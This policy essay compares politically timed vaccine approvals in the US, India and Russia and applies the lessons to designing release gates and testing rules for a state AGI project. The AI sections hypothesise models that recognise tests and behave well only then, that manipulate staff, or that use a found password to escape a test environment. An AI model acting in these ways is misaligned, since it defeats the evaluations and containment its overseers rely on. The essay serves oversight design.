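In 2020, President Trump wanted a COVID-19 vaccine before the November 3 election, and India's medical research council aimed for Independence Day, August 15. Russia's government had no fixed date, as far as outsiders know, but it wanted to be first. These cases may help show how officials respond when a president wants a particular product by a particular day, which statistics on thousands of drug approvals can't show.

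The American regulator waited for the results of a large trial before authorizing a vaccine, while Russia and India each approved one before its large trial had produced results. All three vaccines turned out to work, so these cases are better evidence of how officials handle a political date than of what happens when a hurried approval goes wrong.

### A treatment authorised on the eve of a convention

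In a declared emergency, the FDA can issue an emergency use authorisation for an unapproved product if it finds that the likely benefits outweigh the risks. This requires less evidence than a normal approval. In August 2020 the agency had to decide whether to authorise convalescent plasma, which is taken from the blood of people who have recovered from COVID-19. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-led panel of the House of Representatives, later reconstructed the decision from emails, text messages and an interview with Stephen Hahn, then head of the FDA.

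Officials at the National Institutes of Health thought the evidence that plasma helped patients was too weak, so the FDA went back for more data. According to press reports that the panel cites, Trump wanted plasma authorised by Friday, August 21, because the Republican convention opened the following Monday, and said that otherwise "it doesn't matter". The FDA missed that date. On Saturday Trump accused the agency on Twitter of stalling until after the election, and on Sunday it authorised plasma.

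At a White House press conference that day, Hahn said that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 sick patients. But the 35% was a relative difference between patients given plasma with many antibodies and patients given plasma with few, and it applied only to some patients under 80. If 12 in 100 such patients were dying, a 35% reduction would save about four. Hahn apologised the next day. RECOVERY, a British trial with more than 11,000 plasma patients and controls, later found that the treatment did not reduce deaths.

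### Why the FDA asked for two months

The FDA had more time to prepare for vaccines. Over the summer it told manufacturers informally what evidence it would expect, and it then put this in writing in *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020). It expected a vaccine to cut cases by at least half in a placebo-controlled trial, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%. It also asked companies to follow volunteers for a median of at least two months after the last dose. Reviewers wanted to see about five severe cases in the placebo group so they could check that the vaccine wasn't making the disease worse. The guidance was not binding on the companies or the FDA.

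Krause and Gruber (2020), both senior vaccine officials at the FDA, explained in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* why the agency wanted two months of follow-up. Side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks of the injection, and doctors need some time after that to recognise and investigate them. Early antibodies peak within about four weeks, so researchers who stopped a trial then could mistake brief protection for lasting protection. Two months was already a compromise because of the pandemic, since the FDA normally wants at least six months of safety data before it licenses a vaccine, and a World Health Organization (WHO) draft asked for three months of efficacy data even in an emergency.

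The requirement that half of all volunteers complete two months of follow-up was also enough to rule out a vaccine before the election. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech began their large trial on July 27 and gave the two doses three weeks apart, so even the first volunteers could not complete the follow-up until about October 17.

The extra time lengthened the trial without adding volunteers. By November about 19,500 people had received both doses of the real vaccine. By the rule of three, a trial of that size can rule out only side effects more common than about one in 6,500. Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, was identified as a side effect in 2021, after millions of injections. Its rate was roughly one in 10,000 among teenage boys, the group at highest risk, so another month with the same volunteers would probably not have revealed it.

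### The White House's objection

Trump told supporters that a vaccine might arrive "maybe before a special date". Hahn told the House panel that Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, had asked him to "try to shrink this as much as possible". Hahn also recalled Trump saying that speed would save lives, which was true if the vaccine worked.

Regulators and drug companies had resisted publicly before the dispute over the two months began. In August Peter Marks, the FDA's top vaccine official, told Reuters that he would resign if the government approved a vaccine without evidence that it was safe and effective. On September 8 the heads of nine drug companies promised to submit a vaccine to regulators only after it had proved safe and effective in a Phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing, as Dyer reported in *Covid-19: Pharma companies promise not to bow to political pressure*.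 The FDA's senior regulators were discussing their own statement, according to a New York Times story summarised in KFF Health News' *Rival Vaccine Makers Band Together For Safety Pledge*. Eight of them published one in USA Today on September 10.

That month the FDA sent its draft guidance to the health department and the White House for approval. Officials there questioned whether two months of data was appropriate and asked for changes. On September 23 Meadows reportedly told Hahn that the White House would not sign off, because the guidance would delay a vaccine. That evening Trump called the guidance "a political move". Hahn refused to change the requirement, partly because reporters would notice any change and the public would then trust a vaccine less.

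Marks then found another way to publish the two-month figure. The FDA was preparing a briefing paper for a public meeting of its outside vaccine advisers on October 22, and an appendix to the draft summarised the advice that companies had already received, including that figure. The agency posted the paper on October 6 without asking permission, although Hahn told the White House that it was coming. Meadows phoned later that day and said the formal guidance could go out. Trump called it "another political hit job".

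Two unnamed officials told NPR that nobody had blocked the guidance and that it had gone through review, according to KUNC's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020). Trump's opponents ran the House panel, and Hahn had a reputation to protect. But Trump had said on camera that the White House might not approve the guidance, and the White House approved it within hours of the FDA posting it, so the officials' denial is hard to accept.

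The guidance changed little for the companies, which already knew the requirement. Publishing it mattered more for everyone else, because the White House could then get an earlier authorisation only by openly accepting less evidence than the FDA's own experts wanted.

### Pfizer's stored samples

Neither Pfizer nor the White House could see how the vaccine trial was going. A data monitoring committee of outside experts held the record of which volunteers had received the vaccine. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech had planned for the committee to carry out its first review once 32 volunteers had caught COVID-19.

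On November 9, six days after the election, Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) announced that their vaccine was more than 90% effective, based on 94 cases. They had dropped the 32-case analysis after talking to the FDA. According to STAT's *Covid-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech is strongly effective* (2020), the companies stopped testing samples from volunteers with symptoms in late October and stored them while discussions with the FDA continued. Testing resumed the day after the election, and the committee met that Sunday. STAT concluded that the result would probably have arrived in October under the original plan.

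Outside experts had criticised 32 cases as too few, so the companies had a scientific reason to wait. Trump said they lacked the courage to announce before the vote. In June 2025 the House Judiciary Committee (2025), by then under Republican control, subpoenaed Philip Dormitzer, a former Pfizer vaccine scientist who had moved to the rival company GSK. GSK had told the committee that, according to Dormitzer, Pfizer's three most senior research executives deliberately decided to slow the testing until after the election. The subpoena letter contains this allegation but no finding that it is true. Dormitzer rejected GSK's reading of his remarks and said the team had done "everything we could" to reach the FDA quickly, according to Fierce Pharma's *House lawmakers probe claim Pfizer delayed COVID vaccine data* (2025). Pfizer told Reuters reporters Aboulenein and Erman that science had driven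 the process.

Whatever the motive, the episode shows a limit of independent monitoring. The committee controlled who saw the results, and Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, said he learned them only on November 8. But the company decided when its laboratory tested the samples, and therefore when the committee had results to review. An October result might have affected the vote, but it would not have made a vaccine available before the vote, because the two months of safety data were not due until the third week of November.

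Pfizer applied to the FDA on November 20, and Britain authorised the vaccine on December 2. On December 10 the FDA's advisers debated the data in public and voted 17 to 4 in favour, with one abstention. Hahn told Meadows that evening that the agency would go ahead. The next morning Trump tweeted at Hahn to get the "dam vaccines out NOW", and Meadows called Hahn, who thought Meadows may have hinted that his job was at risk. Press reports said that Meadows had told Hahn to authorise the vaccine that day or resign. The FDA authorised it that day, but it had already decided to, so the threat can't have gained much more than a few hours.

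### India: 44 days to Independence Day

On July 2, 2020, Balram Bhargava, head of the Indian Council of Medical Research, wrote to 12 institutions that were about to test Covaxin, a vaccine from Bharat Biotech and the council. In the letter, quoted by Science Chronicle (2020), he envisaged a launch for public use by August 15 at the latest, "after completion of all clinical trials". Bharat Biotech had completed only its animal studies. Bhargava told the institutions to enrol their first volunteers by July 7 and warned that the council would view non-compliance "very seriously". According to Frontline, the institutions learned only on the day of the letter that they were trial sites, and a source at the council confirmed that there was pressure to hurry.

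The letter allowed 44 days for everything. Even if every volunteer had received a single dose on July 7, two months of follow-up would have lasted until September.

Researchers accused the council of giving in to political pressure, as the BMJ reported in *Covid-19: Indian doctors criticise directive to expedite vaccine trials* (2020). The council replied on July 4 that it was only cutting "unnecessary red tape", but it didn't explain how it had chosen the date, The Wire (2020) noted. It also told reporters that August 15 was the target for trial results and that public use would take longer, according to NDTV. Bharat Biotech's chairman, Krishna Ella, had predicted a vaccine in early 2021, according to The Quint's *ICMR Pushes for Indian COVID Vaccine by 15 August*. On Independence Day, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that three vaccines were in testing, but none was launched.

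Public criticism probably helped defeat the August date, though 44 days was never realistic. It did not stop the regulator from approving Covaxin early a few months later. In September 2020 the regulator had published draft guidelines asking for at least 50% efficacy. On January 1, 2021, its expert committee told Bharat Biotech to speed up recruitment and suggested an interim analysis of efficacy. The next day the same committee recommended approval "in clinical trial mode", citing the public interest and the threat of new variants, and the regulator announced the approval on January 3. The company had injected about 22,500 of the 25,800 volunteers planned for its large trial but had no efficacy result. The committee met in private, and the public could read only its minutes.

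Officials may have hurried in January because India was about to start vaccinating and they wanted an Indian vaccine alongside AstraZeneca's, but no anniversary explains the timing. Early recipients of Covaxin had to sign consent forms. The first efficacy result, in March, was 81%, and the final figure was 78%. These results showed that the vaccine was good, but the regulator did not have them when it approved Covaxin in January.

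### Russia: registration before the large trial

On August 11, 2020, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had registered the world's first COVID-19 vaccine. The developers called it Sputnik V after the first satellite, and the head of the state fund behind it had spoken of a "Sputnik moment". According to the Gamaleya Institute, the state laboratory that developed the vaccine, the health ministry used emergency rules that let doctors vaccinate the public.

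The ministry had data on immune responses but none on protection, and nobody yet knew what antibody level would prevent illness, as BioCentury's *After speedy approval on immunogenicity data, Russia readies Phase III study* (2020) pointed out. Russia's association of clinical trial organisations had asked for more tests the day before. According to The Moscow Times (2020), an official at the health regulator replied that the association was jumping to conclusions and that several hundred volunteers had received the vaccine. The two early studies the developers published in September covered 76 people.

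News reports differed on whether the large trial had begun. Fortune (2020) reported that it had started the week before the announcement, while the wire story *Putin hails new Sputnik moment* reported that approval came before the trial. The developers later said enrolment began on September 7.

The registration was more limited than the announcement. The certificate delayed general circulation until January 1, 2021, The Moscow Times reported. Registering the vaccine had brought Russia publicity four months earlier, but Moscow's clinics did not begin vaccinating high-risk workers until December 5, three days before Britain started its campaign and nine days before the United States did.

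In November, two days after Pfizer's announcement, Sputnik V's developers announced 92% efficacy among more than 16,000 volunteers, based on only 20 cases, in a statement that NovaMedica (2020) reproduced. The Lancet published a fuller analysis in February 2021 that put efficacy at 91.6%, with 16 of 14,964 vaccinated volunteers falling ill compared with 62 of 4,902 who had received a placebo. Scientists led by Enrico Bucci found inconsistent numbers in the developers' papers and asked for the underlying data, but the developers rejected the criticism. A Hungarian study of people vaccinated outside the trial estimated that Sputnik V had prevented about 86% of infections and 98% of deaths, which is reassuring because the researchers didn't depend on the developers' data.

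The European Medicines Agency began reviewing Sputnik V in March 2021 but never approved it. Brazil's regulator refused imports that April, and the WHO suspended its assessment after inspectors found problems at a Russian factory. The objections largely concerned manufacturing and missing documents, issues that a slower approval might have resolved before the vaccine went on sale. In a Levada Center poll early in 2021, 62% of Russians said they did not want the vaccine. The hasty registration may have contributed, but Russians' distrust of their government and of vaccines predated the pandemic.

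### Whether the American wait cost lives

The Pfizer vaccine worked, so some people who died would have lived if they had received it sooner. In December 2020, COVID-19 was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day. The economist Alex Tabarrok has long argued that drug regulators worry about patients harmed by bad drugs and overlook those who die waiting for good ones.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how the two-month requirement alone affected deaths, but a rough one is possible. Gupta, Cantor and colleagues estimated in Health Affairs in 2021 that vaccination had prevented about 140,000 American deaths by May 9 of that year, an average of about 960 a day over the campaign's first 146 days. Pfizer applied for authorisation 11 days after announcing its result. At that average rate, starting the whole campaign 11 days earlier would have prevented about 10,500 more deaths by May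 9. Authorising the vaccine on the day of the result would have moved the start forward by 32 days and prevented about 31,000 more.

Both figures could be well off. Factories were still making the doses, and by the end of December clinics had given only about three million of the 12 million delivered, so an earlier start might have achieved less. But the extra days would have come just before the deadliest weeks of the winter, when each dose for a nursing home resident did more good than an average dose in the spring. Companies needed some of the 11 days to prepare their application anyway.

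Waiting also helped protect public trust in the vaccines, a benefit this estimate leaves out. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they would probably or definitely get vaccinated fell from 72% in May 2020 to 51% in September, when Trump was talking about having a vaccine before the election, then recovered to 60% in November. Starting earlier to save 10,500 lives would have been a net loss if the haste had scared off enough people to reduce the campaign's benefit by more than about 7.5%. For the 32-day version, the break-even point is about 22%. After the September polls, a 7.5% loss is easy to imagine but 22% seems high, so the case for the two-month requirement is stronger than the case for every day of the three-week review that followed.

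Officials in October also didn't know whether the vaccine would work. CureVac, another German company, tested a vaccine based on the same messenger-RNA technology and reported 48% efficacy in 2021, below the FDA's 50% minimum.

### What may explain the differences

| | United States, Pfizer vaccine | United States, plasma | India, Covaxin | Russia, Sputnik V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence requirement published before the decision | Yes | No | Draft only, and the regulator set it aside | No |
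| Efficacy result from independent monitors before the decision | Yes | No | No | No |
| Open meeting of outside advisers | Yes | No | No, but minutes afterwards | No |
| Officials who publicly threatened to resign | Yes | None known | None known | None known |
| Developer with its own reputation at stake | Yes | No, the government sought the authorisation | Yes, with a state partner | No, a state institute and a state fund |
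| Press free to report objections | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly |

The Pfizer vaccine had every feature in the table and Sputnik V had almost none, so nobody can tell from these cases which feature mattered most or whether fewer would have been enough. The countries also differed in other ways. For example, Pfizer's trial was already running when the argument about dates began, while the Russian and Indian developers had barely started theirs.

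The FDA's plasma decision is a somewhat useful comparison with the vaccines, because the agency made it under the same president and before the same election. A free press did not prevent the decision, although reporters and scientists forced the apology. The FDA had published no requirement it could cite and held no open meeting. But plasma went to people who were already ill, and regulators reasonably accept more uncertainty for them than for healthy people.

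Covaxin shows that a published requirement can fail on its own. India's regulator had published the same 50% efficacy requirement as the FDA, but it approved the vaccine without an efficacy figure. The American requirement may have held because Marks and nine companies had committed themselves to it. Marks had said he would resign, and the companies had promised not to apply early. The health secretary could still legally have overruled the FDA, and Hahn later said that the agency should perhaps become independent of the health department.

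The FDA's open advisory process was tested again in August 2021, when President Biden's administration announced, before the FDA had finished its review, that booster shots would begin in the week of September 20. Krause and Gruber, who had defended the two-month requirement, announced their departures within two weeks, reportedly in part over the booster plan. On September 17 the FDA's advisers voted 16 to 2 in public against boosters for everyone aged 16 and over. The agency then authorised them only for older people and others at high risk, so boosters began on schedule but for a much smaller group.

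A secret AI project would have no open meetings and no press coverage of its disputes. An official could still resign but could not explain why, and a contractor could hardly make a public promise about a system the public had never heard of. The project could still write down its requirement in advance and give the test results to independent monitors with security clearances. But Hahn could refuse to change the two-month requirement partly because reporters would have noticed. In a secret project, the only people who knew about such a change might be the ones who asked for it.

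## Institutional designs that let testing delay a release

Reporters were watching when the FDA defended its vaccine rule in 2020, but a state AGI project may have no reporters watching it, so its own rules have to require delaying a release for testing. Several people have proposed such rules, and the United States adopted a much weaker version in June 2026.

### What a gate needs in order to hold

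The people who run a release gate should write its criteria before anyone sets a date for the milestone. Once a date exists, everyone knows which passing score would force a cancellation, and a more lenient score starts to seem more scientific. Besides the passing score, the criteria should specify the exact version of the model, the use that the approval covers, the number and kind of trials, and what counts as a failure, because a project that can't change the score can still argue about anything left undefined.

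Evaluators also need evidence the project cannot withhold. If the project's staff run the tests and pass on a summary, they can leave out a bad result or hold it until after the milestone date. It is safer for evaluators to run the tests themselves on a frozen copy of the model and store the records on a computer that the project's managers don't control. A legal duty to report serious results within a day or so is weaker but still useful.

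The default matters most when time is short. Under a veto rule, a system is released on its scheduled date unless the reviewers object, so a project whose tests need 25 days can get its system out before they finish by starting them 20 days before the ceremony. Under an approval rule, the system can't be released until the reviewers approve it, so starting the tests late delays the release. But reviewers can then hold up a good system by doing nothing. Legislators often respond with time limits, like those that may have made the FDA hurry, but missing a limit need not mean automatic approval. The reviewers could instead have to explain the delay to a legislative committee.

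The people who decide on a release must also expect to keep their jobs if they refuse it. Fixed terms help, and so does a budget that doesn't pass through the ministry running the project. Job security achieves little without the other conditions, since a reviewer who can't see the test records may approve a release based only on what the project shows them.

### A board with the power to refuse

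Hastings-Woodhouse offers the most detailed design for a state AGI project, drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development.

Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with legal power to allow or forbid the project's main steps. Its members would have the same access to data centres, documents and staff as on-site contractors. The president would nominate them and the Senate would confirm them, as with the nuclear boards she uses as models. She admits that expertise is harder to define in AI than in nuclear safety. In a survey of 111 AI experts that she cites, most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She would therefore look for people who have studied loss of control and serious misuse, perhaps from CAISI, METR or the Pentagon's testing agencies. Few people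 have this background, and many of them have already said publicly whether they think anyone should build AGI, which would give a president in a hurry a reason to reject them.

The project would have to stop at set checkpoints: before and after the main training run, before internal deployment, and before anyone gives the model access to new systems, data or computing power. At each one the technical team would present a safety case, and the project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. The proposal doesn't specify how large the supermajority should be. A simple majority would be enough for decisions that are easier to reverse, such as approving new evaluation techniques. That leaves a loophole, because three of five members could approve an easier test, and a fourth might then vote to continue with a model that would have failed the old one.

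Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by telling a designated contact, a senior colleague serving on rotation. While on duty, the contact would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might have to justify the pause to the project's audit and risk teams within the hour, and a credible worry would reach the board a few hours later. Longer pauses would need more senior approval. The president could also order a halt. Similarly, any worker in a Toyota factory can pull a cord that stops the production line. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could abuse this power, and offers a milder version in which staff can only request a pause and others must review the request quickly.

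One design would let almost anyone stop the project but require a supermajority of the board to restart it. Making it easier to stop than to restart is sensible because most of the pressure is to go ahead when a political date is approaching.

Two other teams would support the board. An audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. It might report to a special inspector general, like the one Congress created to oversee spending on Afghanistan's reconstruction. A risk monitoring team would only estimate the probability of a catastrophe, at each checkpoint and several steps ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse keeps this team apart from the people who manage the risks because geopolitical pressure could distort their estimates. She concedes that there is no established method for making them. Even rough estimates would help when a release is tied to a political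 date. If the team's figure dropped from 5% to 1% in the week before an anniversary, the auditors could ask what had changed.

She also argues that pauses are likely, because the project may be unable to make watertight safety cases for much more capable models by the time it could train those models. A government that adopted her rules therefore could not honestly promise AGI by a particular date.

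The design leaves some gaps for politically timed events. Her checkpoints mostly cover training and internal use, so a live demonstration on a national day might not need a vote unless it gave the model new access. She also limits the board to technical safety as far as possible and leaves strategy to others, though she acknowledges that the two overlap. A president could call an anniversary release a strategic decision. Congress could prevent that by specifying in law which announcements, demonstrations and releases need the board's approval.

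### Advice and permission in nuclear safety

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1989, oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. It has up to five members, no more than three of them from the same party. The department must give the board access to its facilities and respond to its recommendations, but it may reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, makes binding rules and can refuse to license a commercial nuclear plant.

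Congress gave safety overseers binding power over private companies but only an advisory role at the government's own weapons sites. A state AGI project would be more like the weapons sites, so legislators who followed the usual pattern would give its safety overseer only an advisory role.

Advice can still have some effect, because the safety board sees the evidence and a written rejection identifies the official responsible. But the energy secretary has 45 days to reply, so a department with a ceremony a few weeks away could hold it before answering. The NRC's power has limits too, as Trump's reactor order showed.

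Congress can make a federal department wait for another agency's permission, as it did with the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, an underground site where the Energy Department buries waste from nuclear weapons work. A 1992 law barred the department from disposing of waste there until the Environmental Protection Agency had certified that the site met its standards. The department had once hoped to open the plant in 1988. The agency certified it in 1998, and the first waste arrived in 1999. Lawsuits and a dispute with the state caused part of the delay, and no president had promised to open the plant by a national holiday. But the requirement held even though both agencies answered to the same president.

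### Regulators, thresholds, clocks and ceremonies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how existing reporting rules could develop into a system where an outside regulator approves releases. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs and share the results of their own safety tests. Independent bodies would later run the tests, and regulators could eventually decide whether to authorise the release of a potentially high-risk model. If the tests didn't show that the model was acceptably safe, the regulator could require more tests, more safeguards or further training. Belfield calls this "release gate regulation".

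In Belfield's proposal, governments could deny advanced chips to companies that don't comply. That would not work on a government's own project, because the government would be denying chips to itself. He also proposes an international agency that would certify countries' rules, and uncertified countries could not import advanced chips. This could put pressure on many governments, but much less on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

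In one respect, American law might make a state project easier to regulate than a company. A company could argue in court that a licensing rule violates its First Amendment right to free speech, although it would probably lose if the rule were well designed. A federal department has no such right to assert against Congress. A president would more likely claim that the Constitution leaves national security decisions to the presidency.

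A published numerical threshold leaves less to judgement. The standard for the waste plant requires that, over 10,000 years, the chance of more than a set amount of radioactive material escaping is below one in ten, and the chance of ten times that amount escaping is below one in 1,000. A standard for AI could also allow minor faults more often than grave ones.

Such a threshold determines how much testing a project needs. If the law allowed a serious fault in no more than 0.05% of uses, evaluators would need 6,000 trials without a serious fault, by the rule of three. At 500 trials a day, those would take 12 days, plus the 12 days assumed earlier for set-up and interpretation. Anyone could calculate this 24-day total before choosing a release date.

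Thresholds apply only to what someone thought to count. A model that behaved well because it recognised the tests would pass. A project would also have a reason to run thousands of short, easy trials instead of a few long ones that might reveal more.

Another approach is to set a minimum testing window that restarts whenever the model changes. This discourages late changes, but it can also discourage repairs. If the window is 25 days and engineers repair a fault on day 20, the release moves to day 45, so they may leave a small fault alone, or change the filters around the model and claim that the model itself is the same. A better rule might require evaluators to repeat every test that the change could affect, plus a random sample of the others. The evaluators, not the project, would have to decide which changes were small.

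A government can also hold the ceremony without releasing the new system. A leader could celebrate an older model that evaluators have finished testing, or show the new one on an isolated machine, where evaluators only need to be sure that nothing can get out. The organisers should prepare this alternative from the start. They should also fix a day, perhaps two weeks before the event, when the programme switches to it automatically if the safety case isn't finished, so that nobody has to ask the leader to cancel.

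### The June 2026 order and the government's testers

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the executive order that Trump signed on June 2, tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". This period therefore ends before the first limited release, which may come well before the public one. The framework covers only models with advanced hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

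Nothing in the framework can stop a release. The order rules out using it to authorise any compulsory licence or clearance, and the law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concludes that developers still control when they release. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The table shows what each period would mean under the earlier assumptions of 12 fixed working days and 500 trials a day, counting five working days a week.

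| Access period | Working days | Days left for trials | Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days (May draft) | 64 | 52 | 26,000 | 0.012% |
| 30 days (signed order) | 21 | 9 | 4,500 | 0.067% |
| 14 days (some in industry) | 10 | 0 | 0 | none |

The change from 90 days to 30 cut the time by two-thirds but cut the number of possible trials by more than four-fifths. However, the government's testers have few staff, so they might not have been able to use all 90 days.

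*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on August 4 that the White House had finished the framework, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. The White House had not published it by September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found it still unpublished on October 13 and listed basic uncertainties, such as which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Unless the criteria are public, outsiders cannot tell whether they changed before a particular release.

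The main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a division of the US Commerce Department. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, published by ABC News on November 8, 2026) reports that the government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Its director lost the job in April within days of being hired, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute now fills in. The center has stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office.

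A closer link to the president may bring the centre more prominence and money, but critics worry that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. That worry would be greater for a state AGI project, because the office receiving the findings might also be planning the milestone's celebration.

Foreign testers could be a second source of evidence. But in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from Britain's testers, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The stated reason was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. That concern is reasonable when a model can find flaws in widely used software, but the request shows that a government can keep an independent evaluator away from a model without changing any law.

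### One release that waited for the government

In 2026, the American government delayed an AI release. On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive told staff that Washington wanted the company to give its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of partners first, with the government "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

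The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described the government's role more mildly than its chief executive had, writing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The company agreed to the limited start but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks.

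*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cites an Axios report that the White House cleared the wide release after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives. The release followed on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. It therefore waited partly on testing, but outsiders can't tell what the tests found or whether OpenAI changed the model as a result. OpenAI had already judged that the model did not cross the company's own "critical" threshold for hacking.

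The government's strongest action that summer came after a release. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreigner, including Anthropic's own staff, could receive its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls unprecedented. An order issued ten days earlier had ruled out compulsory licensing under its own framework but left other legal powers untouched. The department lifted the controls about three weeks after the letter, according to an Anthropic announcement reported by DW.

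Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its restriction voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. OpenAI had reason to agree, having seen what happened to a competitor two weeks earlier.

These events are weak evidence about a state AGI project. The government delayed someone else's product and gave up nothing it had promised voters. It had not announced a political date for GPT-5.6, so testing never conflicted with one. It would also be hard to use the same powers to restrain the government itself, because export rules cover transfers to foreigners and the department that enforces them answers to the president.

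Companies sometimes delay releases without any request from the government. On November 30, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted its chief executive as saying that the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". A government that wanted the same freedom would have to announce its milestones from the start as dates for reviewing progress, after which the release could still be delayed.

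### Whether new laws would bind a government

Members of Congress had made three major AI proposals by early December 2026, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on releases, because developers of advanced models would need approval before releasing them. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would presumably have to decide what counts as dangerous without fixed criteria. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, making it harder for developers to withhold bad results. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

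The proposals target AI companies. If a contractor built the government's AGI, the law might apply to the contractor, but American courts generally presume that a law about "persons" does not cover the federal government unless Congress says so. The regulator would also be in a department whose head the president can dismiss at any time. To bind a state project, legislators would have to name it in the bill and place the regulator elsewhere.

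Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission inspect companies' general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine the developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing such a model, so the Commission would have to step in to stop a launch.

The act also leaves out AI systems that are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. A European government could keep its AGI outside the act by confining it to its intelligence agencies. If the government also used the system in tax offices or hospitals, the act would apply to those uses, because the exemption covers only systems used exclusively for the listed purposes. A public release on a national day would therefore probably bring the system under the act, but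 a military demonstration would not.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, a stage the June order does not cover, and another before release. But these are OpenAI's own rules, and it can change them. If OpenAI built a system under a government contract, the reviews would protect the public only if the contract kept them and gave the company the right to refuse delivery.

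### An anniversary four weeks away

Suppose a government has promised to release its AGI on a national anniversary, 20 working days from now. A full assessment takes 25 working days: seven for set-up, 13 for trials and five for interpreting the results. The evaluators plan to stop the trials early, on day 15, after running 4,000. That afternoon they confirm that in one trial the model found a password and used it to get out of the test environment. Engineers think they can repair the fault in five days.

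| Design | Effect of the finding | On the anniversary | Earliest full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory report | The minister receives a warning | Full release, if the minister prefers the date | Day 20 |
| Board, with four of five votes needed | The project must persuade the doubters | Probably a ceremony without the model | About day 38 |
| Published threshold of 0.05% | None, because the project was already going to miss the threshold | A ceremony without the model | Day 37 |
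| Outside regulator | The regulator stops its review until it has new tests | A ceremony without the model | About day 48 |

When a report is only advisory, the outcome depends on the minister. In the earlier illustration, a serious flaw does 100 units of harm, the official bears a fifth of it, and keeping to the date is worth 2 units to them. Suppose further testing and repairs would again cut the chance of a flaw to 2%. The minister would then wait only if they believed the chance was now 12% or more. If the report puts the chance at 10%, the minister releases the system, although an official who bore all the harm would wait at 4%. Publishing the report could change this by making the minister more answerable, since a minister who bore half the harm would wait at 6%.

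The board could approve a partial safety case on day 20, but that would take four votes. If each of the five members has a 60% chance of voting for release and they decide independently, a simple majority would approve it 68% of the time and four of five only 34% of the time. If all five think alike, because they heard the same briefing or were appointed by the same president, the chance of approval is 60% under either rule. If the board refuses and asks for the full set of trials on the repaired model, the engineers work until day 20, the trials run until day 33, and the interpretation ends on day 38.

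With the published threshold, the password hardly matters. The project needed 6,000 clean trials and had time for only 4,000, so everyone could have known on the first day that the date was impossible. The minister would have had 20 days instead of five to change the event. The government could have hired more people and bought more computers to run 750 trials a day, which is a better response to a deadline than pressuring reviewers. The project might still dispute whether leaving a test environment counts as a serious fault, and it might win if the law mentioned only attacks on outside systems.

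The outside regulator takes longest because its staff have to understand a system they didn't build. The table assumes they need ten days after the last trials have been run and interpreted. They also depend on the project to tell them about the password, unless the law gives them direct access to the test records.

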